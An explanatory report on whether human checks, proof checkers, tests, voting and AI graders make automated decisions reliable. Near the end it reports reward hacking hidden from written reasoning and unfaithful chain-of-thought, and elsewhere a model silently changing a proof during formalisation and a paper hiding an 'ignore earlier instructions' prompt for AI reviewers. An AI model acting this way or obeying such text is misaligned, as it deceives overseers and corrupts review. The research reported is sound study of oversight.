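The margin then determines the sample size. Suppose the hospital gives *n* letters to the doctors and *n* different ones to the program, and both really misroute a fraction *p*. The difference between their measured rates has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To keep the chance of passing a program exactly at the margin to 5%, the measured difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. To give an equally good program an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs room for another 0.84. The margin therefore has to be about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

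*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (2.49 ÷ margin)²

With *p* = 0.05 and a margin of 0.02, the hospital needs about 1,470 letters in each group. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples that number to about 5,900. Many medical trials allow only a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, which increases the sample by about a quarter.

If the program's true error rate is only 3%, lower than the doctors', about 300 letters in each group are enough, because that rate is four percentage points from the limit instead of two. The hospital can also use fewer letters by giving the same ones to the program and the doctors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's pairing method would need about 735 letters instead of two groups of 1,470.

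These trials must be very large when failures are rare, especially if the margin is a percentage of the old failure rate. If the doctors misroute 1% of letters and the hospital accepts a relative increase of 20%, the margin is 0.2 percentage points, and each group needs about 31,000 letters. The MASAI screening trial, which also set its margin at 20%, enrolled more than 100,000 women, and fewer than 2 in 1,000 developed an interval cancer.

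A program can pass and still look slightly worse than the doctors. If the doctors misroute 75 of 1,500 letters and the program misroutes 84, the program's rate is 0.6 points higher, with an upper bound of 1.95. That is within a two-point margin, so the program passes, but the hospital can't claim that it is as good as the doctors. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough to show non-inferiority. In a small trial where the doctors misroute 5 of 100 letters and the program misroutes 7, the difference is not significant, but the program could be 7.5 points worse.

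The hospital has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose one that the program happens to meet. It should also keep comparing new versions with the original doctors. If it compares each version only with the one before, five versions in a row could each pass a two-point margin, and the last could misroute almost 15% of urgent letters, compared with 5% for the doctors.

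## Does a human check make automated decisions more accurate?

A person who reviews a system's answers can correct its errors, but she can also overturn answers that were right. Suppose the system errs at rate *e*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its right answers. Checking then reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

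If a program gets 5% of cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct answers, the review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 200 of the program's 500 errors but introduces 285 new ones.

The reviewer overturns 485 decisions, or 4.9%, which looks about right for a program with a 5% error rate. Her manager may therefore not notice that 59% of her changes make the decision worse. To find this out, the organisation needs a reference standard for at least some cases. It could, for example, mix in old cases whose outcome it already knows.

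The better the program, the more careful the reviewer has to be, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. If she catches 40% of errors, these are the limits:

| Program's error rate | Share of right answers she can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

A legal duty to have a human reviewer does not change this arithmetic, but it can change if some errors do more harm than others. In the first example, the review is worthwhile if each error the reviewer corrects does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as each one she creates. That is plausible if she reviews only all-clears, because a correction may save a life, while a mistaken reversal means one more test.

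### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it, lowers *d*. The reviewer approves errors she would have spotted on her own, or misses a problem because the system did not mention it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It raises *f*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The idea spread quickly in business. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) mention a clothing company that uses an algorithm to help choose what customers receive and puts a personal note from a stylist in every box.

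By contrast, Logg and her co-authors found that lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate. These results are compatible with Dietvorst's, because only Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and an operator who no longer does the job by hand gradually loses the skill she would need to take over. The cases that reach her are also the difficult ones. Bainbridge concluded that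 the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. In the break-even condition, a fall in *e* can also lower *d*.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors may become less skilled at working without AI after they start using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI tools for colonoscopy. Before the tools were introduced, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign anyone at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

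### Together, or whichever is better alone?

Many studies report that people do better with AI support than without it, but this does not show that the person and the system together do better than either does alone (complementarity). If the system alone is more accurate than the two together, the human check makes the decisions less accurate.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. People with AI support did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, an organisation that knew which of the two was better would have done best to use that one by itself.

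The effect depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. People were right about whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the advice is wrong. If so, human checking works best on tasks that people do better than the AI, which organisations have the least reason to automate.

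The review's experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested older predictive systems. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, such as language models. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The estimate of that loss uses only 171 of the update's 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The result is more believable because it agrees with the earlier review, which people conducted on almost entirely different studies.

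Two studies from 2026 looked for complementarity in tasks that matter for overseeing AI. In the first, Xu and colleagues passed GPT-5-mini's doubtful answers to people, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to only about 78%.

An overlapping team then collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Three raters voted on each question. They did so either alone or after seeing three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. Their results fit the break-even condition directly:

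| | Raters alone | Raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Sonnet's errors that raters got right (*d*) | 37% | 21% |
| Share of Sonnet's right answers that raters got wrong (*f*) | 24% | 16% |
| Raters' accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's accuracy | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Seeing the suggestions moved raters towards Sonnet's answer whether it was right or wrong. Raters caught far fewer errors, but their overall accuracy barely changed, so measuring only overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers did not assign the conditions at random, and Sonnet's test answers came from separate runs, so they sometimes differed from the suggestions that raters saw.

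### What people do with wrong advice

To learn how well people catch errors, researchers have to show them enough errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

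In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers written in advance. People then declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it. Across all the conditions, according to IBM Think, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake.

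People consulted the AI less and were more accurate when they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, but they still did worse than people without AI. Whether they had asked for the advice made little difference. When it appeared on the screen without their asking, they declined it only 1% of the time without the financial incentive and 7% of the time with the incentive.

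These figures do not measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Three leading models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly, though all of them failed the hardest one. It is also reasonable to follow a source that is usually right, and participants could not have known that these questions were exceptional. The experiments do show that *d* can be very low when a reviewer has no independent way of checking.

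People may need feedback to learn which systems to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for a wrong answer every time with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

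Many reviewers work without feedback on whether their decisions were right. A doctor may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home, and an official who approves a wrong refusal will find out only if the claimant appeals.

How much reviewers say they trust a system doesn't establish how much they rely on it. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones. But donations to charity didn't differ between people who had talked to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody.

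### Doctors and patients

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 American doctors worked through written cases with their usual reference tools, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, whereas the doctors had no training in using it, so part of the gap may reflect how the doctors asked their questions.

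Similarly, radiologists in one study read chest X-rays no more accurately with AI than without it, and the AI alone was more accurate than the radiologists were either way. This is possibly because doctors count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which raises the chance to 50%. A program then also flags pneumonia. If its result is based only on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, but a doctor who treats it as separate evidence of equal strength will wrongly estimate the chance at 90%.

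Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model mathematically what happens when people make this mistake. When the doctor and the program draw on mostly different evidence, the program's advice helps. When they share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak program makes the doctor's decisions worse, and a stronger one can improve them. When they share nearly all of it, it is best to let one of them decide alone. No experiment has tested all of the model's predictions, but they suggest asking what evidence a program uses that its user lacks, as well as how accurate the program is.

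Members of the public have a harder job, because they also have to tell the system what is wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or choose something in between. Some used one of three models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

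When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models named one about 69% of the time, and the participants themselves listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group was significantly better at identifying a relevant condition and about equally good at choosing what to do. Accuracy therefore fell at two stages. Participants often left out symptoms, as in 16 of the 30 conversations whose opening messages the researchers examined, and then failed to pick the right suggestion from among the wrong ones.

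Neither the models' exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do. Newer models may ask better questions, but a hospital would have to test them with real users to find out how well those users do.

### Judges who override risk scores

The New York bail study compared judges with a program that no court had used. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used data from October 2016 to March 2020 to study judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who saw a program's recommendation and could override it. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges detained 12% of the defendants the program would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

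A judge may override the program because she thinks its risk estimate is wrong, or because she is more lenient than its designers. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the program at her own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the program had released the 70% it rated least risky. As in the New York study, outcomes were missing for the people she jailed, so the researchers estimated them from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

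On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better picking their overrides at random. Several ways of estimating the missing outcomes gave similar results, as did counting only violent crimes.

The better judges had no more experience than the rest. They overrode the program about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the program lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. Unlike the better judges, they became markedly less willing to release people for a while after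 hearing an unrelated case in which the defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

Forbidding overrides would therefore have prevented many errors in this city, but also the corrections that the best judges made. A court could instead measure each judge's record and give more discretion to those whose overrides help, although it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

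Overrides can also spread errors unevenly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a reform in Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, so racial disparities grew. In Virginia, however, a program would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and their overrides prevented some of that harm.

Advice can change decisions without giving the judge new information. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She suggests that judges who release someone on a program's advice expect less blame if the decision turns out badly. If so, judges have a reason to follow the advice whether or not it is right.

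### Designs that help

Making reviewers decide before they see the advice can reduce automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people stop and think in an experiment with 199 participants. With these designs, participants followed wrong advice less often than when they immediately saw a recommendation with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction may choose less effective software.

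People who decide before seeing the AI's advice tend to stick to their decision, even when the AI is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including diagnoses by skin specialists and judgements about fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time but accepted its right advice only 34% of the time.

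Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It was less accurate than giving advice when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time.

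The published averages give a rough check of the break-even condition. People who received advice corrected the AI in about 10% of all cases and wrongly overruled it in about 14%. With the tie-break method, both figures were about 6%. On average, then, the method seems to have been about as accurate as the AI alone, while keeping a person involved in every decision.

Whether it can do better than that depends on how good the people are. The AI loses only when both people disagree with it, so their shared answer has to be more likely to be right than the AI's. If all the errors are independent, people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, this means

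(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*))² > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Suppose an AI and two equally accurate people each choose between the same two options, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent and the AI is right 90% of the time, the vote is more accurate than the AI alone only when the people are each right more than 75% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they need to be right more than about 91% of the time. If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, they need to be more accurate than this.

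The method also takes more work, because a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Nobody has yet run it in these settings. Berger and colleagues calculated what it would have achieved by combining decisions that people had already made alone. In practice, reviewers might take less care if they know that a colleague will settle disagreements.

An organisation can limit the extra work by sending people only selected cases. The MASAI breast-screening trial did this successfully, using the program's risk score to choose which scans a second radiologist would read. Results for language models are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and rater group. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the people or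 the model alone, whichever was better. As with confidence-based routing generally, it is hard to identify the cases that people will get right and the model will get wrong.

People and AI can also divide the task between them. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though this is only a correlation across experiments. The division has to suit the question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break up the questions where its answers were most doubtful and pass the hardest parts to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not rise on spotting deception. For deception, the model had created parts about the topic of each conversation, such as gardening, so none covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

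### Do explanations help reviewers?

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's reasons nor showing its confidence had a significant effect. Their 2026 update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Reviewers who see explanations may spot more errors, or they may only accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are.

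Experiments that measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately support the second reading. Amin and colleagues summarise several in which explanations did not reduce people's reliance on wrong advice, and some in which explanations increased it. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, advice with explanations helped skin specialists no more than advice alone.

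Human checks may work better when people get feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and recorded whether participants were ever told the right answers. Explanations were associated with combinations that beat both the person and the AI when participants got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The finding is tentative because few of the studies gave feedback and none of this evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately varied it. It fits the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they found out when it had been wrong.

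An explanation can also help by making the answer quicker to check. Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This worked best when the explanation narrowed a long text down to one claim that raters could look up. On tedious questions, raters tended to accept a wrong suggestion without checking it, and they often settled on the first answer when the second was right.

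## How can an answer be tested when people cannot easily check it?

A person can often check an answer that she could not have found herself. To factorise 1,022,117 by hand, she might have to divide it by all 169 prime numbers up to 1,009. If a program outputs the factors 1,009 and 1,013, she can check them with one multiplication. Computer scientists use the name NP for yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

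The difficulty of checking an answer depends on what it claims. A dispatcher can confirm that a delivery route is under 500 km by adding up the distances, but confirming that no shorter route exists may mean ruling out a huge number of others. Confirming that a program has a particular bug is much easier than confirming that it has none. A forecast or a business strategy may have no quick check at all. It helps to ask an AI system for evidence along with its answer, such as the number of the contract clause that imposes a penalty, though this won't reveal a clause that the system missed.

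Research mathematics lies in between, because following a proof is usually easier than inventing one but can still take specialists months. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that they were hard to verify without expert review. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), one attempt that at first seemed likely to be correct had to be reassessed after experts criticised it.

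### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, a small program called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the reader doesn't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. She still has to check that the proof doesn't assume anything that should have been proved. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", or add a claim as an axiom, but Lean can list both.

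She also has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, because a statement copied symbol by symbol from a paper can change its meaning. For natural numbers in Lean, for example, 2 − 3 is 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 is 3 rather than 2.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such mistakes, made when AI agents translated a long proof from quantum computing into Lean. An early version of one lemma assumed that an object with the required properties existed, although the lemma was supposed to construct it. Other discrepancies were faults in the original paper, and human supervisors decided each time whether to correct the paper or the translation.

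*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol translated almost a whole algebra paper into the language of the proof checker Lean in eight days. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in the proof that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But when the translation was finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on assumptions the paper did not make, so Lean had not yet verified the theorem as the paper stated it.

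Even if the statement is right, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

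They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

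Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the reader needs. A reader who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean version once she has checked its statement and definitions, but not if she wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate in her own work, because Lean never checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This limits full automation, but a specialist can still compare one theorem's statement with its translation, which usually takes much less time than checking the proof.

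### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. That is roughly 156 results if each family has one main result.

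A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI's own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

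The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because few people had read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He is concerned about the manuscripts that have no Lean version, which are the majority. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in or near his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had been checked in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

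Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed, partly because some papers are very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) could not follow the solution to one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

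The release also gives little information about how often the model succeeds. The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would at least let mathematicians see what kinds of problem it fails on.

Lean doesn't test whether a result is new or whether it credits earlier work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with a Lean proof for each. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

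Outsiders cannot yet check some claims because the supporting work has not been released. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

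### Code that passes its tests

A computer can run software tests, just as it can check proofs in Lean, but the tests only try particular cases. A program that always returns an empty list will pass a test that only checks whether its output is sorted. Tests also rarely check whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study for METR by Whitfill and colleagues, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed fixes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Their reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the actual problem. To see how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also showed them human fixes that the projects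 had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and the estimate of one half is adjusted for that strictness.

The agents couldn't revise their fixes in response to comments, as human programmers normally do when a fix is rejected. The study therefore shows how much work remains after the tests pass, but the agents might have been able to do that work with feedback. An organisation that automatically adopts code as soon as it passes the tests relies on the first attempt.

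### Voting

When no mechanical check exists, an organisation can ask several systems and take the majority answer. Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Now suppose all three systems fail together on 6% of cases, perhaps because they learned the same mistake, while each is still right 90% of the time overall. Each then errs on another 4% of all cases, or about 4.3% of the remaining 94%. If those errors are independent, two or more systems err together on another 0.5% of all cases, so the majority is right about 93.5% of the time.

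| | Independent errors | Shared failure on 6% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| All three agree | 73.0% | 88.5% |
| Answer is right when all three agree | 99.9% | 93.2% |

Shared failures most reduce the reliability of unanimous answers, which people are most likely to accept without checking. About one unanimous answer in 700 is wrong when the systems' errors are independent, compared with about one in 15 when the systems share failures. Adding systems that fail in the same way cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 94%.

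Language models appear to make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but large, accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

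In their 2026 study of safety-related questions, Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model were correlated, and found 0.60 on a scale where 0 means no relation. Between a model and a panel of three people, the correlation was 0.41. Two systems that each err on 10% of cases are both wrong on

0.1² + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

of them. That is 1% if the errors are independent, 4.7% at a correlation of 0.41 and 6.4% at 0.60. The example of three systems that fail together on 6% of cases is thus not far-fetched, although the researchers deliberately chose tasks that models found difficult, and the correlation may differ on easier ones.

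A second opinion from a person may therefore be more useful than one from another model, even if the person is no more accurate. Someone who always picked the right answer when either source gave it would be right 74.9% of the time with the two models, but 78.1% to 79.1% of the time with a model and a panel. An organisation that can only afford models should measure how often they are wrong together on its own cases before it treats their agreement as evidence that an answer is correct.

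### AI graders

Developers often have one language model mark another's answers, because it is fast and cheap. The study that made this popular, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

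These agreements concern preference, which is easier to match than correctness. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, it misjudged them in 14 of 20 trials. It failed in only three when it had a reference answer, but a grader is most needed when no such answer exists. *JudgeBench* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on pairs of answers to difficult questions, with one answer in each pair objectively right, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

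AI graders have also been far too generous with proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), human experts marked models' solutions to the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, and most of the models scored below 5%. AI graders gave some of the same solutions up to 20 times as many points. Newer models are surely better at grading proofs, but AI reviews still missed the gaps in the algebra paper in 2026.

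AI graders make some errors that are unrelated to the difficulty of the question. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 with the standard prompt gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Graders also tended to favour longer answers, and possibly their own. Goel and colleagues found that graders give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, so using a grader from another company doesn't fully solve the problem.

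An author can also exploit a grader on purpose. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to ignore earlier instructions and review the paper favourably. The text was in one of the figures, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper.

Base rates matter for AI graders as they do for medical tests. If a grader passes 95% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and half the proofs it receives are sound, then 83% of those it passes are sound. If only one in ten of the proofs it receives is sound, that figure falls to 35%. Rejections are no easier to interpret. In the Information Age article, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked about one of OpenAI's high-profile results and replied that it was "a serious hallucination". This reply tells us little unless we know how often the model rejects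 correct proofs in this way.

An organisation can estimate both rates by giving the grader answers that experts have already marked, including plausible wrong ones. It can also show the grader each pair of answers in both orders and discard verdicts that change with the order.

### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

A checker can examine a model's written reasoning as well as its answer, but Pan and colleagues warn that the reasoning may not show how the model reached that answer. If a program recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's debts as the reason, the checker needs to know whether the recommendation was actually based on something else, such as the applicant's postcode.

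*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, used hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is honest.

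The researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and justified each answer with different facts. GPT-4o mini showed such a pattern in 13% of the pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

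One objection to the hint experiments is that a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. METR tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to reason through a hint to use it, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. Written reasoning therefore seems better evidence about long calculations and plans than about a simple bias, such as one against a postcode.

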